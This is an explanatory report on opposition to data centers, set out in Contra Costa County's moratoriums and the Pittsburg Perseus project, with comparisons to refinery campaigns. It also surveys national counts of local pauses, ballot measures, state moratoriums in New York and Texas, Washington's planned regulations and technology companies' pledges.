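Contra Costa County has some of the Bay Area's fiercest opposition to data centers, KQED reported, although San José has the region's biggest wave of proposals. Activists in the county liken the data centers to the refineries and power plants that industrial companies built near their homes. That history explains much of Richmond's campaign and some of Pittsburg's, but it has little to do with Oakley, which acted first.

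### One approved project and three pauses

Oakley, a suburb at the county's eastern end, has no refinery. Its dispute began with the Bridgehead Industrial Project, a plan for ten large buildings on 164 acres. According to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Urgency Ordinance for Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the developer dropped data centers from the plan during the hearing, and the council approved the rest 4 to 1. Council member Anissa Williams still wanted a moratorium, and the council adopted one unanimously on April 14. In May it extended the moratorium to April 14, 2027, according to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Extend Moratorium on Data Centers for 1 Year* (2026).

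The permanent ban that Oakley approved in November is not yet in force. Focal News' *Contra Costa Cities Race to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that the ban needs a second vote, expected by the end of the year, and would take effect 30 days after that vote. The moratorium should apply until then.

Richmond's council adopted a 45-day pause on new data centers on September 15 (Khalid, 2026, *Richmond approves pause on developing new data centers*) and extended it weeks later. Nobody had proposed a data center there. Communities for a Better Environment (CBE), which has campaigned against refinery pollution for decades, organized a dinner and a rally before the vote. In its announcement, *No Data Centers in Richmond*, CBE called a moratorium "the first step towards a ban".

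Both cities would have trouble showing the immediate threat that California requires. Oakley's staff listed harms that data centers had caused elsewhere, but neither city had a pending application when its council voted. But a lawsuit is unlikely while no developer has a project to lose.

In Pittsburg, AVAIO Digital plans a three-story, 99 MW data center called Perseus on 22 acres of a former city golf course, as the first of three phases. The council approved it unanimously in November 2024. At a crowded meeting in June 2026, Mark Linde, who had organized neighbors through the social network Nextdoor, asked for a two-year moratorium and a citizens' oversight committee, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Teachers and a local chapter of the progressive group Indivisible also spoke against the project. A petition to stop it gained 13,000 signatures in a week, equal to about a sixth of the city's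 population, although people from anywhere can sign.

Jordan Davis, the city's development director, said the city had gone "above and beyond" to inform people through hearings and emails. Afterward the city created a webpage about the project and promised ten days' notice before the project returned to the council, according to Contra Costa News' *Pittsburg Launches Webpage on AVAIO Data Center* (2026). By September officials had paused further action while they consulted residents. The October moratorium covered later phases but not Perseus.

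By then the dispute had become hostile. Council member Arlene Kobata, who supports the project, said a woman had grabbed and shoved her at a public event and that others had sent her death threats, Maxwell reported. Mayor Dionne Adams condemned the threats.

The June protest looked more like an ordinary neighborhood campaign than an offshoot of the refinery movement. The Stop Pittsburg Data Center coalition has a clearer connection to that movement. Marifer Miranda, a member, told reporters that the group was concerned about every data center in the city because of the area's industrial history, and mentioned the refinery in Martinez.

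### What happened at the refineries

Richmond's best-known accident happened in August 2012. A cracked pipe at Chevron's refinery released a flammable white vapor that quickly ignited, according to KQED's *California’s Clean-Air Program for Polluted Communities Faces Crossroads*. The US Chemical Safety Board found that about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

Martinez, between Richmond and Pittsburg, has had several refinery accidents. On Thanksgiving night in 2022, the Martinez Refining Company released more than 20 tons of refinery dust, which settled on homes and cars. Residents formed Healthy Martinez in response. In February 2025, officials told neighbors to stay indoors because of a fire at the same refinery. A federal agency also investigated two large fires within a month at Marathon's refinery in the city, according to a headline in KQED's *Bay Area Lawmaker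 Takes on Trump Over Federal Chemical Safety Agency, Again*.

These accidents gave residents good reason to distrust companies' assurances, and they left the county with people who know how to fill a public hearing. But CBE is the only organization with a clear public role in both the refinery and data center campaigns. It is unclear whether CBE belongs to the Pittsburg coalition.

### Environmental justice and the local data

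Activists use the term "environmental justice" for the claim that pollution falls unfairly on poorer and minority communities. Shiva Mishek of CBE described the industrial corridor as working class, Black and Latino, and said companies therefore feel "more emboldened" to build there. Richmond is 45.5 percent Latino and 16.4 percent Black, according to census figures in Focal News.

Local data support the claim that these communities carry a heavy burden. A January 2026 study by PSE Healthy Energy, a research institute, found some of the county's highest air pollution in its western and eastern parts. It attributed the pollution to the Chevron refinery, a coal terminal in Richmond, a power plant in Antioch and transportation. The Bay Area Air District found that people who live closer to the Chevron refinery face a higher risk of cancer. That finding has little bearing on Pittsburg, which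 is more than 20 miles from the refinery, but Pittsburg is close to the Antioch power plant.

It is harder to show why the industry is there. An organizer for the Asian Pacific Environmental Network, which works with immigrant communities in Richmond, told Grist that its members live beside a refinery "because of racism". For data centers, the power grid is a simpler explanation. AVAIO advertised access to seven high-voltage lines and cheap power through Pittsburg's city-run utility, according to Contra Costa News' *AVAIO Digital Partners Achieves Major Milestone for Pittsburg Technology Park* (2024). Towns with old power plants tend to have such lines, so past industry can attract new industry to the same neighborhoods even if no developer considers who lives there.

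Richmond council member Sue Wilson made a more political version of the argument. She said many people assume that "wealthier cities can afford to say no to this kind of development" while Richmond must take what it can get. Her argument makes a pause with no project to stop easier to understand, because Richmond is using it to tell developers in advance that it will say no too.

### Reading permits before the deadline

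Refinery campaigners learned that they could lose a case by discovering a permit too late. In 2013 the air district, without notifying the public, let the pipeline company Kinder Morgan handle crude oil at its rail terminal in Richmond. CBE and other groups found out months later and sued in March 2014. The courts dismissed the case because the groups had missed a 180-day deadline, and an appeals court confirmed in 2016 that the deadline applied regardless of when they had learned of the permit.

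Many Pittsburg residents were in a similar position. California usually allows only 30 days to challenge an environmental review after an agency files notice of its decision, and the June protest came 19 months after the council's vote. Amhari Perkins, who started the petition, said she learned about the project from a council member's Facebook post. The city had posted the legally required notices at the library and City Hall, but the name "Pittsburg Technology Park" gave people little reason to suspect a data center.

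Perseus still lacks several permits, though it is unclear which ones. Residents should look first for the air district's permits for Perseus's 37 diesel generators, since those permits could limit how many hours the generators are tested and how much exhaust they emit.

### Challenging the environmental review

The Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group, did sue in time. It filed against Pittsburg 28 days after the approval, arguing that the city had not properly considered greenhouse gases, water, wildlife, traffic and noise, according to the group's *Lawsuit Pushes California City to Reevaluate Data Center’s Environmental Harms* (2024).

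The best refinery precedent is *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010), about a Chevron expansion. The appeals court threw out the environmental report partly because it never made clear whether the new equipment would let Chevron refine heavier crude oil, which can cause more pollution. Without knowing that, the city couldn't judge the project's effects.

Pittsburg has the same problem with electricity, because the site could grow from 99 to 500 MW. Residents would learn little from a review of the first building about the noise, exhaust and power lines of the full campus. The Center settled its case in December 2025. The agreement requires a separate environmental review for later phases, which is probably its most valuable term for the neighbors.

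The settlement also leaves opponents of Perseus without the group best equipped to fight the first phase in court, because the Center dropped its lawsuit and agreed not to oppose that phase. Residents who had no part in the agreement can still object, but most of them learned of the project after the deadline to file their own lawsuit.

### Measuring the air

In 1994 Unocal's refinery in Rodeo leaked a toxic solution for about two weeks. Afterward, local campaigners began using a cheap air sampler made from a plastic bucket, a bag and a small pump. They could sample the air while they could still smell something and send the sample to a laboratory, instead of waiting for an inspector. Residents also won monitors along the refinery's fence.

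A bucket air sampler would be less useful beside a data center, because generator tests are short and air samples don't measure noise. Residents would need a continuous nitrogen dioxide monitor, a record of when the generators run, and low-frequency sound recordings.

Perseus isn't built yet, so Pittsburg can still measure conditions beforehand, a chance the refinery towns never had. The middle school near the site would be a sensible place to start.

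### Bargaining for benefits

In 2024, Chevron agreed to pay Richmond $550 million over ten years, and in return the city withdrew a ballot measure to tax the company's refinery. CBE and the Asian Pacific Environmental Network had campaigned for the measure.

The Pittsburg settlement is tiny by comparison. AVAIO will pay $750,000 into a fund for climate projects in disadvantaged parts of the city, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Agreement Secures Renewable Energy, Recycled Water for California Data Center* (2025). That is less than a tenth of one percent of the first phase's $800 million budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because a conservation group negotiated the fund and the city also expects tax revenue, which City Manager Darin Gale put at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $30 per resident.

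Chevron also had much more to lose than AVAIO, which mainly faced a delay. Chevron could not move its refinery, and voters could have taxed the company every year.

Several of the settlement's other terms resemble promises AVAIO was already advertising in December 2024: recycled water, solar panels and carbon-free electricity. The agreement usefully made such promises legally binding and added insulated walls, low-noise equipment and surveys of turtles and owls. But none of the terms that the Center announced limits the diesel generators, which would probably have been a high priority for a group concerned mainly with the neighbors' air.

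### Construction unions

Refinery campaigns have often set environmental groups against unions. When a judge halted the Chevron expansion in 2009, building unions blamed the groups behind the lawsuit for lost jobs. The Nation (2023) described a deeper conflict, since closing the Richmond refinery, as activists there wanted, would have eliminated the jobs its workers were fighting for.

In Pittsburg, the building unions support the data center. Tim Sbranti, who leads the county's building trades council, told the June meeting that his organization had been involved for eight years, according to Contra Costa News' *Residents Blast Pittsburg City Council Over Data Center Approval* (2026). The city expects more than 1,000 construction jobs but only about 30 permanent ones on site. A data center therefore has strong union support before it opens but, unlike a refinery with its decades of permanent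 jobs, few workers to defend it later.

Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Fortune (2026) that if his members refused data center work, "the data centers would still be getting built." That may be true of the country as a whole, but the argument is weaker in a city whose council can refuse a project and whose unions help elect the council. Oakley also approved the Bridgehead buildings without data centers, so construction workers can still get jobs there. Other cities could copy this compromise.

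### How far the comparison holds

A refinery is much more dangerous to live near than a data center. It keeps large amounts of flammable and toxic material under heat and pressure, and one failed pipe can send thousands of people to a doctor. A data center stores diesel fuel and often batteries, which can burn, but it has nothing that could cause an accident on the scale of the 2012 refinery accident in Richmond.

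Everyday pollution also differs, because a refinery emits continuously while Perseus's generators are for emergencies and tests. The California Energy Commission lists 37 engines of 3 MW each. If all of them ran at full power for 100 hours a year, they would emit about 53 metric tons of nitrogen oxides at the rate estimated for Texas, less than 3 percent of the estimate for the Southaven turbines. People who already breathe refinery and power plant pollution can reasonably object to any addition, but these generators are unlikely to cause health effects like a refinery's.

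Refinery and data center projects are more alike in how they reach a community. A company offers tax revenue and construction work, most of the important information is in technical documents, and the people closest to the site often hear about it last. Meredith Stevenson, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that nobody would let a large industrial plant into town without first studying its effects on neighbors. That argument is sound even though a data center is safer than most such plants.

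A later phase in Pittsburg could be physically much more like a refinery if it generated its own power from gas all year. AVAIO doesn't appear to be planning this, since PG&E has committed to supply the project. The city could use the separate review of later phases to make grid power a binding condition, before a shortage of grid capacity gives the company a reason to ask for turbines.

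## How widespread the pauses are, what they achieve and how states and companies respond

Oakley, Richmond and Pittsburg are among the nearly 500 towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or a ban by early October 2026, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is a little over 1 percent of the country's approximately 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. The share of realistic data center sites under restriction is probably higher, because most small towns lack the land and power lines that a hyperscale developer needs.

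### Why the counts differ

The most detailed count is Michael Bommarito's dataset, which is also the source of the Connecticut and Colorado inventories used earlier. It contained 223 moratoriums in April 2026. According to its *Methodology* page, the dataset also covers pauses on battery storage, solar, wind and cryptocurrency mining, so the number for data centers alone is lower. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) reports that at least 24 local governments in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had paused data centers by April.

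The dataset gives every entry a status, such as active, extended, replaced, expired or pending. Counting all the entries overstates the number of moratoriums in force. In April, for example, neither of the two entries in *Connecticut Moratoria* was in force.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 223 | Local moratoriums on data centers and four other uses |
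| Chang | June 30 | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent data center restrictions since 2023 |
| McGuireWoods | August | More than 100 | Local governments with outright bans or restrictions |
| ABC 10 News | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban |

Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that local governments had adopted the vast majority of these measures in 2026, mostly in the Midwest and South. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives a much lower total, probably because it is out of date or counts only stricter measures.

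The number of moratoriums has clearly grown since the spring, but the totals don't reliably show how fast because each source counts something different. In Georgia, almost 40 local governments had approved a moratorium by August, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That is about two-thirds more than Bommarito's minimum in April, which gives a rough idea of the growth, though the two trackers may use different definitions.

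### What "blocked or delayed" means

Local opposition "blocked or delayed" at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

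These totals include the full price of both projects that will never open and projects that may open a few months late. A six-month delay to a $1 billion data center adds $1 billion to the total, although the developer might lose only a few percent of that in interest and higher costs. Some headlines are more misleading because they don't mention that the totals include delayed projects. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) presents the second-quarter figure this way.

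The firm Relae counted 16 data center cancellations caused by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). It valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Local governments stopped more of them by formally denying applications (seven) than through zoning bans (four), and developers withdrew the other five.

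Even $64 billion overstates what the industry lost. In the earlier example of a $1 billion project, servers and other equipment accounted for $700 million, and a company that loses one site can install the same equipment at another. Developers also have a reason to announce large investments while seeking approval, so some of these campuses might never have reached their full size.

### How much construction the pauses have held up

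SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, checked each project inside local moratorium areas. In October, it found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity there and judged only three projects likely to be delayed. Those three account for about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11 percent of the total. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

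Moratoriums did not delay some projects, for the same reasons as in Aurora and Seattle. Many developers already had protection from new rules, and others did not need the paused approval until after the pause was due to end. Some moratoriums did not cover the site or the permit in question.

The audit gives good evidence that local pauses aren't stopping the national buildout. It is less useful for judging what a pause does for a town. A forecast of known projects can't include a campus that a developer didn't propose because of a moratorium, or show whether a project that went ahead ended up with quieter fans or a wider buffer.

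SemiAnalysis has disputed larger claims too. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim in its title to an April Bloomberg article. That article was about shortages of electrical equipment, much of it from China, so it offers little evidence about local opposition.

The pauses could have a larger effect in 2028. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect 62.2 gigawatts of new US data center capacity that year, and developers haven't started building most of it. Barkin et al. worry mainly about pauses by states, which can withhold permits that towns don't control.

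### Polls and the November ballot measures

Most Americans seem to oppose having an AI data center nearby, but the size of the majority is uncertain. McGuireWoods reports 70 percent opposition, while TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports 59 percent. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from differences in wording, sample or date, so the two figures don't show a trend. Both figures measure opposition to data centers in people's own communities, which doesn't necessarily mean opposition to the industry.

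In the November election, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side favoring restrictions won 40 of them, according to Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counted measures in 13 states. The state counts may differ because some trackers include advisory questions and votes on a single site's zoning along with bans.

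Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments to restrict hyperscale data centers, and all ten amendments passed. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed them. Jessica Baker, a founder of the group, said several won more than 70 percent of the vote, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala and Granville.

A question usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have collected signatures or persuaded a council, so these measures come from communities where opposition was already strong, not from a random sample of the country. The results are still better evidence of local opinion than a crowded hearing, and they cast doubt on the idea that a small, loud group is behind the pauses.

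Opposition crosses party lines. Barkin and colleagues compared 20 nominees for governor in states with large construction plans. Nine wanted a pause on new data centers and 11 wanted conditions, with each position split about evenly between the parties. Ruddock reported that pro-industry political groups spent millions of dollars on the election and achieved little.

### Do people object to the buildings or to AI?

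The votes don't show whether people oppose AI or the data centers themselves, because someone who fears AI and someone who dislikes a constant hum would vote the same way. The reasons reporters collected are mostly about the buildings and who pays for them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cited electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasized utility costs and pollution.

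Fairness is also a concern. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials close schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". Ending tax breaks might address that objection, but installing quieter cooling systems would not.

To estimate how much of the opposition is to AI itself, a pollster could describe the same building to everyone, with the same size, noise and power use, but tell only half of them that it would run AI, then compare the two groups' answers. Until someone does this, the best guess is that most people object to the buildings and the bills, and that distrust of AI companies makes them less willing to believe a developer's promises.

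### What happens when a pause ends

Few pauses have run their full course. About 130 of the 223 in Bommarito's data dated from 2025 or 2026 and were still in their original term in April, according to *Known gaps and limitations*, a page published with the dataset. The table sorts places by what they did next, where that is known.

| What followed the first pause | Place | Details |
|---|---|---|
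| Size limit | Groton, Connecticut | No data centers above 12,500 square feet |
| New standards | Aurora, Illinois | Six-month pause; pending projects could continue under the new rules |
| Ban | Oakley, California | Approved in November 2026, with a second vote still to come |
| Longer pause | Larimer County, Colorado | 30 days grew to about 13 months |
| Longer pause | Monterey Park, California | 45 days, extended to January 2027 |
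| Repeal, then new review requirements | Hill County, Texas | Followed a developer's lawsuit |
| Court order against the pause | Imperial County, California | County began writing another |

No place in the table let its pause lapse with nothing to replace it. That probably reflects news coverage more than how local governments behave, since the press is more likely to report a new ban than an expired pause. Nashville's pause was due to end on December 1, and the 120-day pause that Hillsboro, Oregon, adopted in July should have ended in November. It is unclear what followed in either city.

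The Baltimore County, Maryland, council voted unanimously in February to pause permits until the end of 2026 at the latest, and told the planning board to deliver a study by October 1, according to S&P Global (2026). This timetable was better than most because it left three months to turn the findings into rules. When a study arrives in the last week of a pause, an extension follows almost automatically.

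Permanent limits can also cover only part of a city. AI Now Institute's *Prohibit or Restrict Data Center Development* recommends Atlanta's ban on data centers in the zoning district around the Beltline, a loop of trails and parks on old rail lines. The ban keeps data centers off land the city wants for housing and shops, and leaves industrial areas open to them. This approach suits a large city much better than a small town, which may have only one industrial area with houses on every side.

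Extensions are the hardest outcome to judge. Larimer County's first extension was part of its plan, but a city that extends a one-year pause without having drafted its new rules has mostly wasted the year. Residents can check on progress by asking to see the draft a few months before the pause ends.

### Whether construction just moves elsewhere

The most common criticism of local pauses is that they only send data centers to the next town. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that capital "relocates" when a community refuses a project. Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centers, so it has an interest in the argument, but individual cases support it. NE Edge went from Groton to Waterford and then bought land in Killingly, and Vantage gave up a site near homes in Aurora and looked for another.

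It is much less clear that pauses have moved much construction to other towns. If local moratoriums had delayed only three projects by October, they can't yet have pushed many known projects elsewhere. Denials may have moved more. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing new proposals in towns that border one with a pause to proposals in similar towns farther away, before and after the vote.

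Moving a project is also sometimes the right result, since a campus on remote industrial land exposes fewer people to noise and exhaust than one on a residential street. But moving it won't help with regional electricity prices, and the new community may have weaker rules.

Supporters of pauses reply that delay wins better terms. This is plausible, but it depends on how good the developer's alternatives are. Suppose a site would cost a developer $50 million less than its second choice, perhaps because it is closer to a substation. The host town can ask for up to $50 million worth of payments, quieter equipment and wider buffers before the developer would do better to leave. If the second-choice town then adopts a long pause, and the third choice would cost $80 million more than the first, the limit rises to $80 million.

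A pause in one town can strengthen its neighbors' bargaining position. It does less for the town that adopts it, because the delay makes that town's site less valuable to the developer. The town gains mainly by using the time to learn what its site is worth and to write its demands into law.

There is little direct evidence of better terms. Iceotope says local governments still reject plans that include closed-loop cooling and noise limits, which suggests that many communities want to refuse a project rather than bargain over it. Barkin and colleagues expected that, whoever won the election, developers would start paying for the infrastructure they need. They mention credits toward household electricity bills, but their example comes from Australia, where the developer AirTrunk offered the community A$37 million, or 1 percent of the budget for its A$3.7 billion project.

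### States that have paused data centers

No statewide pause became law in the first half of 2026. Early in the year, legislators had introduced 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, and none had passed its first chamber, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. Maine's legislature later passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April (The Star, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026). In May, Uptime Institute's *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (2026) concluded that opponents were turning to narrower rules because bans kept failing.

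That conclusion was out of date within weeks. On June 4 both houses of New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers above 20 megawatts (MW), according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). The Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, ION Analytics reported. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium.

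Hochul's order is narrower than the bill. It pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Because of the words "or can consume", a developer can't escape the pause by promising to use less power than the building could draw. But a 49 MW project, ten times the size of the largest data center now running in Connecticut, can still go ahead.

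Texas followed on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centers until the state had audited them, according to McGuireWoods (2026). On September 21 the state's environmental agency also stopped issuing permits to data centers. Without the permit freeze, developers who couldn't get a grid connection might have installed gas turbines instead, as happened in Southaven. Barkin and colleagues call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast, since the state accounts for nearly 30 percent of the capacity they expect in 2028.

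The length of the Texas freeze is now a political decision. The grid operator, ERCOT, plans to file its audit on December 10, but the filing doesn't reopen permitting. Governor Abbott, who lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, could lift the freeze before he leaves office in January. Hinojosa has called for a moratorium until the legislature passes restrictions. If she keeps the freeze through the legislative session, which ends on May 31, it will have lasted about eight months.

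| State | Measure | Size covered | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on state environmental permits | 50 MW or more | In force since July 2026, for up to one year | Linklaters |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections and environmental permits | Unclear | In force until the state reopens approvals | Barkin and colleagues |
| Oregon | Pause on the use of state land and on air and water permits | Unclear | In force until July 2027 | Barkin and colleagues |
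| Maine | Statewide moratorium | Unclear | Vetoed in April 2026 | The Star |
| Oklahoma | Moratorium until November 2029 | Unclear | Proposed | The Star |
| Pennsylvania | Three-year moratorium | 25 MW | Proposed | Rockefeller Institute |
| Vermont | Moratorium until 2030, with an impact study | 100 MW | Proposed | Rockefeller Institute |

The proposals differ widely in the size of data center they cover. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* compares proposals with thresholds from 1 MW, low enough to cover some company server buildings, to 100 MW, which would exempt all but the largest campuses.

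State pauses can delay projects that local ones can't. An owner whose zoning application is protected from new local rules usually still needs an air permit for its generators, and a state that has stopped issuing those permits can hold up the whole project. This broader reach also means that a state pause stops a well-designed campus in a town that wants one along with a bad project beside a school.

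More states may act in 2027. Ruddock reported that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have called for pauses. In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) looked at Arizona, Kansas, Ohio, Oklahoma and New Hampshire, where Governor Ayotte had just proposed a pause.

### Washington State's choice between rules and a pause

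Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington wants to regulate data centers without a moratorium. On November 30 he promised "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the entire United States", according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026). Two legislators, Beth Doglio and Victoria Hunt, are preparing the bills. Ideas under discussion include prices that keep data center costs off other customers' bills, stricter water standards, and public reporting of electricity and water use. The state would also forbid public agencies to sign nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

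A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wants Washington State to halt all new data center construction for three years. Its best argument is that developers could otherwise file before new rules take effect, because the state protects complete applications from later land-use changes. The legislature meets from January to late April, and most new laws take effect 90 days after it adjourns, so developers could have about eight months from Ferguson's announcement to file under the current rules.

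But filing early would protect developers from only part of Ferguson's plan. The state's protection covers zoning and similar land-use rules, and a developer can't use it to lock in a tax exemption or an electricity price. A short pause on new applications until the rules take effect, like the one in San José, would deal with most of the remaining risk. A three-year pause would be hard to justify unless the legislature failed to pass the rules.

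The tax part of the plan looks smaller than the governor's description suggests. Ferguson said the budget would end "what's essentially the last tax break for data centers", saving $25 million a year. Legislators had already ended an exemption for replacement equipment worth around $50 million. Yet Front and Centered, an environmental justice organization, counted almost $200 million in data center tax breaks in 2025. The governor's office didn't answer Sundberg's question about the remaining $125 million or so. Existing data centers may be keeping exemptions they already earned, or the two totals may treat local taxes differently. Legislators should find out before accepting that this is the last tax break.

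### Who can overrule a town

State legislatures can overrule local governments to allow data centers or to block them. The amended New Hampshire bill that the Senate tabled in May would have forced towns to allow data centers on commercial and industrial land. A South Carolina bill would forbid local governments to approve data centers above 5 MW until the legislature adopts statewide rules, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Pennsylvania's proposal would strengthen local control by expressly letting municipalities prohibit data centers.

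The federal government has less direct influence, because zoning power comes from the states. Uko reported that President Donald Trump said communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". That is harsh on places like Bow, whose officials are seriously weighing the tax revenue. It is also a poor description of Texas, where a Republican governor stopped new connections statewide.

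Some Democrats in Congress want to go further than any state. In November, several who are due to take leading posts in the House urged a national moratorium, according to the planning news site Planetizen. A bill described by S&P Global would require companies to disclose their data centers' energy and water use and ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. The export ban is meant to keep a national pause from sending construction abroad. Either measure would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so neither is likely to become law soon.

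### Company promises and how to check them

Technology companies have responded to the opposition by making public commitments. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, put back more water than it uses, and not ask host towns to cut its property taxes. CBS News reported from Quincy that the company was still promoting these pledges in November.

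These promises address real complaints, but how much they help depends on their wording. A company can return water to a different river basin from the one that supplies the town, or decline local tax breaks while still using state exemptions, which in many states are worth more. The electricity pledge is the most valuable of the three, but it is also the hardest for residents to check because the contracts are often confidential.

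Washington state legislators tried to make such promises binding with House Bill 2515, but it failed in the state Senate in 2026 after intense lobbying by Amazon, Microsoft and other large technology companies, Sundberg reported. Ferguson now supports similar proposals, which would make developers cover their own electricity costs, much as Microsoft has promised to do.

Microsoft may still have been sincere. The bill also dealt with water, clean energy and disclosure, and the company may have objected to those parts or to the details of the price rules. But a company that intends to keep a promise loses little when the law requires it, and benefits if its competitors must do the same. Microsoft should explain which provisions it opposed.

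Promises about secrecy are easier to check, because a town clerk can quickly confirm whether the town has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Amazon's cloud business has said it will stop using these agreements for data center projects, and Google has begun to do the same, according to Barkin and colleagues. The change could matter a great deal to residents, who in Bow and Pittsburg learned about projects late and by chance. It helps less when a developer such as Global Common plans the site before looking for a technology company, because the developer has made no such promise.

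If Amazon and Microsoft support a bill in Washington's next legislative session that makes developers pay their own electricity costs, towns elsewhere will have more reason to trust the companies' pledges. If they help defeat it again, councils would have good reason to rely only on promises written into a permit or a signed contract.
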